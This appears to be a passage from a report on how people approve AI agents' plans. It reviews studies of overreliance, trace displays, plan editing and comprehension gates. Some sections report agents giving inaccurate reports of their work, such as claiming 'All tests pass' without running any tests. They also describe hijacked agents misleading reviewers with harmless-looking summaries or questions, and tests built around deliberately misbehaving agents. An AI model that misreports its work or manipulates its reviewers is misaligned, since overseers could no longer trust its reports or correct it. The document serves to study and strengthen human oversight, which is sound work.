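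A planted fault never runs, but in this test the agent may carry out whichever option the approver picks, so both options must be acceptable to the company and to the people they affect. Approvers should agree in advance to occasional tests in which the agent's recommendation is random. After they choose, but before the agent starts work, the assessor should tell them which recommendations were random so that they can still change their choice.

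## Presenting a plan so that its faults can be seen

When approvers miss a fault, the cause may be the screen as much as the approvers. The account clean-up plan, for example, never mentions the forty paying customers. A company that has measured poor understanding can therefore try changing what approvers see. The obvious change, showing them more information, mostly failed when researchers tried it with earlier AI systems. For an agent, this information could include its reasons, its sources and its trace, which is the record of its steps and their results.

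### When an explanation is worth checking

Those earlier systems usually gave a single answer, such as the number of calories in a photographed meal, along with an explanation. Designers hoped that people would reject an answer if they saw that its explanation was bad. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier experiments instead found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. In some experiments, people who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong.

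Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone checking an AI's calorie count for each ingredient has to estimate those calories themselves.

They tested this account with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance, because following a coloured line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. Written directions such as "left, left, up,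 right" did no better than no explanation. In another version, the line changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

A simple inequality captures the main idea. Suppose an approver believes that a plan has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, which would cost *L*. A check costs *k* and finds a share *s* of such faults. Checking is worth the effort if

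*k* < *psL*.

The check must also take less time than working out the right plan from scratch, or the approver might as well do that. If one plan in 100 has a serious fault, such a fault would take 50 hours to repair, and the check finds 80 per cent of faults, the check is worth up to 24 minutes of the approver's time. A better display can make the check quicker or help the approver find more faults. But a display can also make the plan look safer than it is. If a column of green ticks persuades the approver that only one plan in 1,000 is faulty, she will think the check is worth at most 2.4 minutes.

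*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly concludes that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer. Most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The mazes were a favourable case because the walls were visible and the highlighted route showed exactly where the AI went wrong. An agent's explanation of the clean-up wouldn't reveal the mistake in this way, because nothing on the screen shows that some of the accounts are in use.

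### Three studies of an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft, of how people find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants mostly judged work the agent had already finished, so the results apply to plans only by analogy.

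In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the standard display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

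The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, and the second was a written answer with links to screenshots as citations. The third listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

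| Display | Wrong outputs recognised | Correct outputs accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8 min 45 s |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but people also spent the longest on it and went back to the full trace more often. Some found it hard to follow because it no longer showed the order of events.

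For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and a coloured symbol marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the outputs were wrong.

Accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong outputs with each display, 13 of 24. The whole gain came from two correct outputs that people had wrongly rejected when using the standard trace.

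Confidence did change with the new interface. On a seven-point scale, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 among people who accepted a wrong output and fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7, among those who accepted a correct one. With the standard trace, people were noticeably less sure of their mistaken acceptances than of their correct ones, so a manager could have used low confidence as a reason for a second look. With the new interface, the two averages were nearly equal, so low confidence no longer gave that warning.

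The new interface seemed to save time. People who correctly rejected an output took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy that would appear in ordinary work.

### What twelve people can settle

Twelve people are enough to reveal that a display has a problem. If half of those whose agent made up a price fail to notice, designers should know about it, even if the true share who would miss it is 30 or 70 per cent.

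These results are not enough to rank the displays. In the second study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 22 to 59 per cent for the flowchart, and from 45 to 81 per cent for the list of requirements and assumptions. Those intervals treat every judgment as independent, although each participant made several. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to catch. Eight of the 12 participants had already used Magentic-UI in the first study.

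The third study had a sounder design, because the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, but it was very small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54 to 70 per cent, a study would need about 140 independent judgments of wrong outputs for each display, and this one had 24. It can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly better established, since the interval for its size starts just above zero.

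### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, the most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong output was that the agent's process looked sensible. One participant wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows little except the process.

A sensible process is weak evidence that an output is correct, because agents produce one for nearly every task, including those they get wrong. Suppose that 80 per cent of all outputs are correct, and that the process looks reasonable for 95 per cent of correct outputs and 85 per cent of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise an approver's estimate that the output is correct only from 80 to about 82 per cent. Evidence that rarely accompanies a wrong output, such as the youth price on the aquarium's own website, would be far more informative.

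An outline of the process also leaves out the details where the agent went wrong. "Find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare with the annual pass" is the right method for the aquarium task, and it reads the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. The account clean-up has the same problem, since its procedure is sound but its first step selects the wrong accounts. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command.

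Visible evidence can reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong outputs because screenshots supported them, but didn't open all the screenshots. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. The green marks may have added to this, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the trace contained a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, the interface marked that requirement as met.

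In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified a defect when it made an automatic check fail. When the checks passed despite the defect, they often missed it and remained confident. An approval screen should therefore run checks that expose hidden faults where possible, and show the results.

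### A diagram that improved understanding

Most studies of displays measure whether people find errors. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also directly tested whether people understood what the agent had done. Their software turns a finished task into a diagram in which each box is an operation and the lines show where the data went. Users can open a box to see its inputs, settings and outputs, and can run that step again.

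Twenty regular users of AI agents each reviewed two or three finished tasks, some with only the chat window and some with the diagram as well. The chat window showed the prompt, the agent's progress and the results. Participants judged whether the agent had completed the task correctly, then described its steps and tools, and answered questions about how it had done the work.

| Measure | Chat only | Chat and diagram |
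|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's main steps recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Share of its tools recalled | 66% | 84% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Errors detected | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

All five differences were statistically significant. People rarely named steps the agent had not taken, with or without the diagram, so the diagram mainly helped them give a fuller account.

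The diagram helped more with some types of error than others. In one task, the prompt had mixed up two groups of articles, so the agent sent each group to the wrong place. Five of six people noticed this with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. In another, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a location in Europe. The diagram contained no sign of that mistake, and three of six people caught it with the diagram, compared with two of six without it. The hardest error to find was a missing connection. The agent had read a list of existing customer reviews but never used it to filter out duplicates. Nobody found this using the chat alone, and only two of six found it with the diagram, where a missing line is easy to overlook.

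Every task contained an error, so the error-detection result has no false alarm rate and can't show whether the diagram made people better at telling good work from bad or only more suspicious. The comprehension scores don't have this problem, since suspicion doesn't help anyone recall which tools an agent used. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure how long the reviews took.

These results seem to conflict with those for Microsoft's flowchart, which was also a diagram of steps but performed poorly. One likely reason for the difference is that two of the four errors in the later study changed the structure of the diagram. In the aquarium task, a flowchart would look the same whether the price was real or guessed. The later diagram also let people inspect the data at each step. Participants reached a correct judgment in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the prompt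 and the output, but in only one of the ten in which they looked only at the output. Careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, so a company can't assume that telling everyone to do so would have the same effect.

Two smaller studies also found that redesigned traces helped people answer questions about finished work. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight participants answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with its interface and 80 per cent with an existing dashboard. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about ten programming sessions more accurately and quickly with a visual trace than with the standard log. Many such questions involve finding something specific in the record, which is easier than approving a plan without knowing what to look for.

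### Letting people edit the plan

The studies discussed so far concern finished work, but *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plans before the agent carried them out. The researchers recruited 248 people online and gave each six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a television repair and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers rated three of the plans as flawed and three as sound.

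About half of the participants could edit the plans by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the others had to accept them as written. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

Most participants trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit, the published figures imply that participants distrusted the same share of flawed and sound plans, 13 per cent, so their trust did not distinguish between the two kinds (zero sensitivity, in signal detection terms). Being able to edit did not significantly improve how well trust matched plan quality on any task, and made the match worse on the alarm task.

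This finding is less damning than it looks, because a plan's quality did not always predict the result. The agent repaid a credit card correctly 78 per cent of the time from a flawed plan when nobody intervened, but it almost always failed to book the right trip from a plan the researchers had rated as perfect. A participant who trusted the first plan and doubted the second would have predicted the results well but scored badly on both plans.

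Letting people edit the plan helped when one plan was flawed and did harm when some others were sound. The currency plan put two trades into a single step, although a tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action per step. The agent never completed both trades without editing and did so in 10 to 13 per cent of cases with it, so most people had either missed the problem or failed to fix it. In the alarm task, where the original plan was sound, the success rate was 89 to 95 per cent without editing and 75 to 82 per cent with it. Across all six tasks, neither form of involvement reliably improved the results.

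In the travel task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 5 per cent to over 20 per cent when people could correct the agent's actions as they happened. Nobody could have found the mistake by reading the plan, because it wasn't there. Even with high-quality plans, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are out of date. The participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan and correct result. But the main finding, that people trust a tidy plan whether or not it is sound, probably still applies. Newer agents make fewer mistakes but also write more convincing plans.

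### The agent's summary is not enough

Agents also depart from plans that people have approved. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, actions and final reports in 5,851 real programming sessions. On average, agents dropped about 28 per cent of the steps they had stated, but this didn't make developers any more likely to correct the work later. The final report mentioned, on average, only about 9 per cent of the actions taken, though some omission is unavoidable because a typical session had 59 actions.

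More worryingly, when an agent departed further from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the agent's actions. An approver who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they match, even though the agent didn't follow the plan. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but according to the log it had only searched the text of the test files and had not run any tests.

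While an agent is paused partway through a plan to ask for a fresh approval, the screen should show the software's log of actions next to the plan and mark which steps have a matching action. When participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* had to follow the agent's written plan and its live actions in separate panels, eight described switching back and forth and often missing actions.

### A new approval screen for the account clean-up

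The original screen showed five steps and an approve button. A better one might contain the following, in this order:

1. **Result of the dry run.** "The plan would delete 1,200 accounts. 40 belong to paying customers whose programs still connect."
2. **Requirements.** "Accounts are no longer in use: false for 40. Every account is in the export file before deletion: not checked."
3. **Assumptions.** "The agent treats no login as no use. Counting connections as well would take these 40 accounts off the list."
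4. **Steps.** A diagram shows where each step gets its data. Clicking a step opens the exact command and the accounts it would affect.
5. **Undoing it.** "Backups expire seven days after deletion. After that, only the export file remains."
6. **Choices.** Approve, leave out the 40 accounts, suspend all the accounts for a month, or send the plan back.

| Element | Reason for including it | What remains untested |
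|---|---|---|
| Result of the dry run | Vasconcelos and colleagues eliminated overreliance in a small group by marking the exact error. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people notice visible failures | Whether this works for plans, where the fault is harder to grasp than a line through a wall |
| Requirements | This format had the highest catch rate in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Whether leaving out green ticks prevents false confidence |
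| Assumptions | Half of the people whose agent guessed a price didn't notice | Whether software can pick out the assumptions that matter |
| Diagram of steps | It improved comprehension of finished work in the study by Wu and colleagues | Whether a diagram of future steps does the same |
| Undoing it | The answer key treats this fact as essential | Whether approvers notice it and understand the deadline |
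| Choices | Four of the 12 people in the first Microsoft study wanted options besides accepting or rejecting | Whether the options lead to better plans, since editing harmed some sound ones in the study by He and colleagues |

The requirements have no green ticks because a tick should mean that something other than the agent has checked the fact. "Not checked" is less reassuring than a blank space, which an approver might take to mean that all is well. The agent's summary of its approach is also left out because most participants in the third Microsoft study ignored a short summary of this kind, and a reasonable-looking approach misled people in the second.

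The diagram would also expose the problem of a failed export, because step 3 takes its list of accounts from step 1 and not from the export file. But this error is a missing connection, and only two of six people found that kind of error in a diagram, so the screen also states it in words, as a requirement that nobody has checked.

If the manager leaves out the 40 accounts, the software should repeat the dry run and show her what changed before asking for her approval. Otherwise her edit could introduce a fault that the first dry run didn't cover. For a similar reason, participants in the first Microsoft study asked for clearer displays of changes to a plan.

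In the Microsoft studies, the researchers wrote the assumptions by hand. An agent can't list an assumption about customers who connect without logging in if it has never considered them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent didn't point out to its user. Until such software is reliable, a company could have its database engineer write a list of common assumptions for each kind of plan.

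If the dry run can identify the forty customers, the software should probably remove them without asking anybody, since the problem is already known. The screen is more useful when the right response depends on what the company wants, for example if some of the forty contracts are about to end. Neither the screen nor an automatic rule will reveal a problem that nobody thought to check for. The dry run finds these customers only because someone decided to match the accounts against the billing records.

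To test the new screen, the company could randomly assign approvers to the old screen or the new one and give both groups a mix of faulty and sound plans. It should measure comprehension, catch rate, false alarm rate, time and confidence. Because the new screen both adds facts and arranges them differently, a third group should see the same facts in a plain paragraph above the original five steps. If this group does as well as the one with the new screen, the added facts made the difference, and the company doesn't need to build the diagram.

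## Requiring a prediction, an answer or a pause before approval

Even a good approval screen fails if the approver doesn't read it. Some designs therefore make approvers do something before the approve button works. Researchers call these **cognitive forcing functions** because they interrupt a quick, habitual decision and push them to think about it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent systems and describes prompts that already let people edit an action's details or attach comments to an approval. Careful approvers may use these options, but others can ignore them. The table shows four ways to require more than a click.

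| Design | What the approver must do | Why it might help | How to get past it without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Wait a few seconds | Clicking at once no longer saves time, so the approver may as well read | Look away until it ends |
| Typed confirmation | Retype a name or number from the request | People have to look at a word to copy it | Copy the letters without thinking |
| Question | Work out something about the plan | The approver has to connect the plan to its consequences | Guess, or remember last time's answer |
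| Prediction | State the plan's effects before seeing the agent's explanation | The approver can't borrow the agent's reasoning, and may notice when the two disagree | Write something too vague to be wrong |

Questions and predictions can serve as **comprehension gates**, which withhold the approval button until the approver responds. Delays and typed confirmations are meant only to make the approver pay attention, but researchers have tested them much more thoroughly.

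### Pauses and retyping in hospitals

Doctors sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's electronic record. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a dialog that made doctors in five emergency departments wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent at once and were still 24.8 per cent below the old rate two years later. The lasting effect is encouraging because doctors might have learned to ignore the dialog. But the study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall.

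In a randomised trial, *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to one of three groups. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click to confirm them. Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The third had no extra step. Compared with no extra step, clicking reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent, and entering the details reduced them by 40 per cent.

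Both studies counted orders that somebody withdrew and promptly placed again for a different patient. Adelman and colleagues checked such events and found that 76 per cent were real wrong-patient orders. The method misses mistakes that nobody noticed, but this should affect the trial's three groups similarly unless the extra steps changed how often people noticed mistakes.

These mistakes are slips. The doctor knows which patient she means but has the wrong record open, so a moment's attention is enough to correct the mistake. Retyping could prevent the same kind of slip with an agent. For example, an engineer who means to approve a deletion in the test database could notice the error when asked to type "production". Retyping would do little for the account clean-up, because a manager could type "delete 1,200 accounts" correctly and still not know about the forty paying customers.

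### Security dialogs that force people to look

Software designers have tried to direct attention to the one part of a dialog that matters. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues hired people to review online games. One game seemed to require a Microsoft program, and a dialog asked whether to install it. For some participants, the dialog gave the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft". The table shows how many people installed the program with five of the dialogs the researchers tested.

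| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Pop-up asking the user to look at the publisher | 53 of 97 (55%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |
| Moving highlight and five-second delay | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) |
| User moves the mouse across the name | 31 of 86 (36%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| User retypes the name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

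With the ordinary dialog, the false name made almost no difference to how often people installed the program. Retyping halved installations from the false publisher and hardly affected those from the real one. If refusals of the real program count as false alarms, sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 0.1 to 0.7, so people became better at telling the two publishers apart, not just more cautious.

Retyping a name did not guarantee understanding. Of the 31 people who typed "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the program, eight couldn't pick out that name from five options afterwards. The other 23 could, but had installed the program anyway. In pilot tests, people who recognized the name and still installed the program often misjudged the risk, saying they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

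In a second experiment, a game asked participants for permission to access files, and the obstacles mostly made them more reluctant in general. Without any obstacle, 51 per cent allowed access to every file on the computer and 57 per cent allowed a harmless request to store a cookie. With a highlight and a five-second delay, the shares were 27 and 36 per cent. Extending the delay to ten seconds lowered them to 19 and 24 per cent. Each delay group had fewer than 40 people, but the longer delay seems to have discouraged people from approving safe requests about as much as dangerous ones. A company that measured only the catch rate would have mistaken this general reluctance for better judgment.

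Habituation could undo these gains. In the 2014 study *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly before its text changed. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. Some of the attention-drawing designs also lost their effect with repetition, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not.

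Varying a warning's appearance is less intrusive. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that slight changes led people to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time". Permission prompts could vary in the same way with almost no extra effort from the approver. But if the changes are random, they don't indicate which prompts are dangerous, so they can only help keep the approver paying attention.

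### Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, make their own choice first, or click a button to request it.

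When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the right ingredient to remove only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people with a forcing function and 49 per cent for people without any AI. Forcing functions therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. With forcing functions, the share of people who removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested fell from 64 to 48 per cent.

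Across all questions, though, forcing made no significant difference. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent, which would have cancelled out the gain. Some participants may simply have become more willing to disagree with the AI. Forcing may still be worthwhile for agent plans, because approving a bad deletion is far worse than rechecking a good one.

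The three forcing functions did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting, although it may have been too small to detect a difference. Choosing an ingredient is also easier than predicting what a plan will do to a company's systems.

### Questions about plans written by a language model

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI plans in a newer trial, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps.

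After seeing the plan and draft, participants in one group chose a step and said what the AI had assumed when writing it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most. In the raw results, it did significantly better than asking what would happen if a step failed, but not significantly better than the "Proceed" button.

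Their adjusted analysis seems to reverse that result. After accounting for differences between participants and tasks, it gives an accuracy of 33 per cent for the assumptions group and 52 per cent for the "Proceed" group. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent, but they are not. The adjusted analysis also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw results show lower accuracy. Accidentally counting mistakes as correct answers in the adjusted analysis would explain both reversals. The accuracy rates would then be 67 per cent for the assumptions group and 48 per cent for the "Proceed" group. Even so, the difference between these two groups was not significant after allowing for multiple tests. The trial therefore doesn't establish that either kind of question works better than a plain button.

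The questions were meant to prompt reflection and had no right or wrong answers, so participants could continue whatever they wrote. A gate that checks answers against a key might work better or worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some participants to examine steps they had skipped. Participants' ratings aren't a reliable guide to which design works. In the main trial, they rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, but it did not significantly improve accuracy.

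### The pilot presented at DEF CON 34

The cybersecurity teacher Rita Sabri has designed a more direct test of comprehension gates for agents. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026, compares three designs. The first is an ordinary confirmation, and the second requires the approver to type a plain-language prediction of the agent's action before approving. In the third, the agent writes questions to help the approver check its work.

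The planted faults include changed settings, one action substituted for another, omitted side effects, misleading summaries and replaced software components. The study measures how often people catch these faults and how often they flag sound requests. It compares predictions with what the agent executes and with an independent record of the facts, without relying on the agent's description. The pilot takes place in high-school computer science classes.

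Sabri has also built open-source software that makes an agent misbehave in the same way each time, so other researchers can repeat the test. The abstracts describe the method but give no catch rates, false alarm rates or number of participants for the comparison, so anyone who wants to cite the pilot as evidence that gates work needs to find its results first. Even good results would come from students, who may be more used than professionals to answering questions about what they have read.

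In a related talk, Sabri describes a working prototype that generates questions about risky changes, and promises examples of gaps it caught and of cases where it slowed people down without much benefit.

If a prediction doesn't match the agent's action, the approver may have misunderstood a sound request, or may have understood it correctly while the agent was about to do something else. Either is a good reason to stop, but only the first should count against the approver. The software needs a dry run to find the mismatch before the agent acts.

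### Why the agent should not write the questions

An agent that has misunderstood a task will write questions based on the same misunderstanding. In the account clean-up, it might ask, "How many unused accounts will this plan delete?" and expect the answer 1,200. A manager who knew that forty of them were in use and answered 1,160 would be marked wrong, while everyone who had accepted the agent's mistake would pass.

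A hijacked agent could do more damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. An attacker could use questions similarly, by having the agent ask about the export file's format and the wording of the email. The approver would feel thorough after answering correctly. Sabri's study tests whether a compromised agent can use questions in this way.

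The questions should instead come from the answer key. A company can save work by writing template questions, such as "How many of the affected accounts belong to paying customers?", for common kinds of plan. Ordinary software can then fill in the answers from the dry run. A second language model could suggest more questions, but a person should check them, especially if the model has seen only the agent's plan.

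### When a check becomes a ritual

Buçinca and colleagues list checklists among the forcing functions that medicine uses. Surgical teams, for example, stop to confirm the patient, the operation and other details aloud. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and serious complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

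Ontario then introduced checklists across the province. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before the change with the three months after it at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither difference was significant, although the hospitals reported using checklists in nearly all operations.

One explanation is that many teams completed the form without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. Urbach and colleagues did not watch the teams at work, so they couldn't confirm this. The first study had no control group and may have overstated the benefit, and the Ontario results are also compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death. But the reported rate of use did not guarantee a large improvement. Similarly, a company's report that "100 per cent of approvals passed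 the comprehension gate" would not guarantee that people understood the plans much better.

Approvers can pass a gate without thinking if they have memorised the answers. If every deletion plan leads to the question "How long do we keep backups?", people will soon type "seven days" automatically, and may keep doing so after the policy changes. Answers that depend on the particular plan are harder to memorise. Similarly, in consent research, people who retake the same quiz may learn only its answers. A gate should also look different from everyday pop-ups, because *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings.

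People may also get around the gate by pasting its questions into another AI system, asking a colleague for the answers or splitting a large plan into small ones that don't trigger it. Many Claude Code users have already turned off much simpler checks. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects professionals in fields such as medicine to tolerate more friction but says that users of everyday products usually abandon tools that demand mental effort.

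Annoyance may be a smaller problem than that suggests. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex but did not find the task more difficult. Their average preference score was 3.6 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.8 for simple explanations, a difference that could be chance. However, they were paid to take part for about 15 minutes, whereas an approver may face a gate every day.

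Forcing functions may also help some people less than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured **need for cognition**, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Both groups improved by about 20 points on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove. Simple, specific questions may therefore be fairer than open-ended ones. If some approvers still struggle, a short conversation with someone who knows the system is probably more useful than making the approval step harder.

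Time is the easiest drawback to calculate. Doctors in the study by Green and colleagues spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each dialog, or 2.1 minutes a shift according to NEJM Journal Watch. Because wrong-patient orders are rare, this added up to 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each one prevented. Retyping took slightly longer in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, adding 6.2 seconds to each ordering session, or four seconds for people who were used to it.

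For an agent, suppose that a gate takes *k* seconds, a share *p* of plans is faulty, and the gate raises the catch rate by Δ*c*. The time spent for each additional fault caught is

*k* / (*p* × Δ*c*).

If a gate takes two minutes per plan, one plan in 100 is faulty and the gate raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points, catching each extra fault takes nearly 17 hours. That is worthwhile if a fault takes 50 hours to repair. If only one plan in 1,000 is faulty, the time rises to 167 hours, not counting the time lost when the gate leads people to reject sound plans.

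### A prediction gate for the account clean-up

In the running example, the gate would come before the approval screen that shows the dry-run results. The manager first sees her original instruction and a description that ordinary software generated from the agent's commands: "Select 1,200 accounts with no login for 24 months. Export them. Delete them from the live database. Email the owners." The agent's explanation and the dry-run results stay hidden. She can check company records and ask colleagues, but she can't ask the agent.

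She then answers three questions, one at a time, without going back.

| Question | Answer key | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| How many of these accounts belong to customers who pay us now? | 40 | Any number from 20 to 80 |
| What will people outside the company notice first, and when? | Paying customers' programs stop working at step 3, before the emails go out | The answer must mention both the failure and its timing |
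| If an account is missing from the export file, how long after deletion can we restore it? | Seven days | "Seven days" or "a week" |

The first question accepts a range because a manager who expects 30 paying customers has recognised the danger, while one who expects none has not. Software can mark the first and third answers, and a colleague with the answer key can mark the second. There is no total score because missing any one of these facts voids the approval. Answering "I don't know" also keeps the button locked, but the software records it separately from a wrong answer.

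If she answers the first question wrong, the software waits until she has finished all three, then shows her prediction next to the evidence: "You predicted 0. The dry run found 40." She can change the plan, send it back or reject it. She can't retry the question, because she has just seen the answer. If she still wants to approve the plan unchanged, she has to give a reason, and a second person who hasn't seen her answers must go through the gate separately.

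If she changes the plan, the software repeats the dry run and shows her a new question. Suppose she adds an exception for accounts with a connection in the last 90 days. The new question could be, "A paying customer's program connects once a year, and last did so six months ago. What will happen to the account?" The plan would still delete the account. A manager who predicts this understands how her exception works and can see that it needs another change. If she gets it wrong, she has learned that the first plan was dangerous but doesn't yet understand her exception.

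If all three answers are correct, the full approval screen opens. The manager could still approve the original plan, knowing that it will cut off forty customers, because the gate checks only her predictions. The software should prompt her for a reason in that case too.

Memorising "40" won't help her with the next plan, but she may learn to check the billing records whenever an agent proposes to delete accounts. That habit would be more valuable to the company than a correct answer.

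To test whether the gate works, the company could randomly assign plans to the gate, an ordinary approve button, or a delay as long as the gate usually takes. All three groups should include planted faults. Without the delay group, the company couldn't tell whether the questions helped or people only needed more time. It should measure general understanding separately, with unannounced questions about plans that had no gate.

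## Choosing which decisions to put to a person

A company can require approvers to pass a two-minute comprehension check for a few plans a day, but not for every command an agent runs. Someone who can spend 30 minutes a day reviewing agents' requests has three minutes for each of ten requests, or six seconds for each of 300. How well an approver understands one request therefore depends partly on how many others the company sends them.

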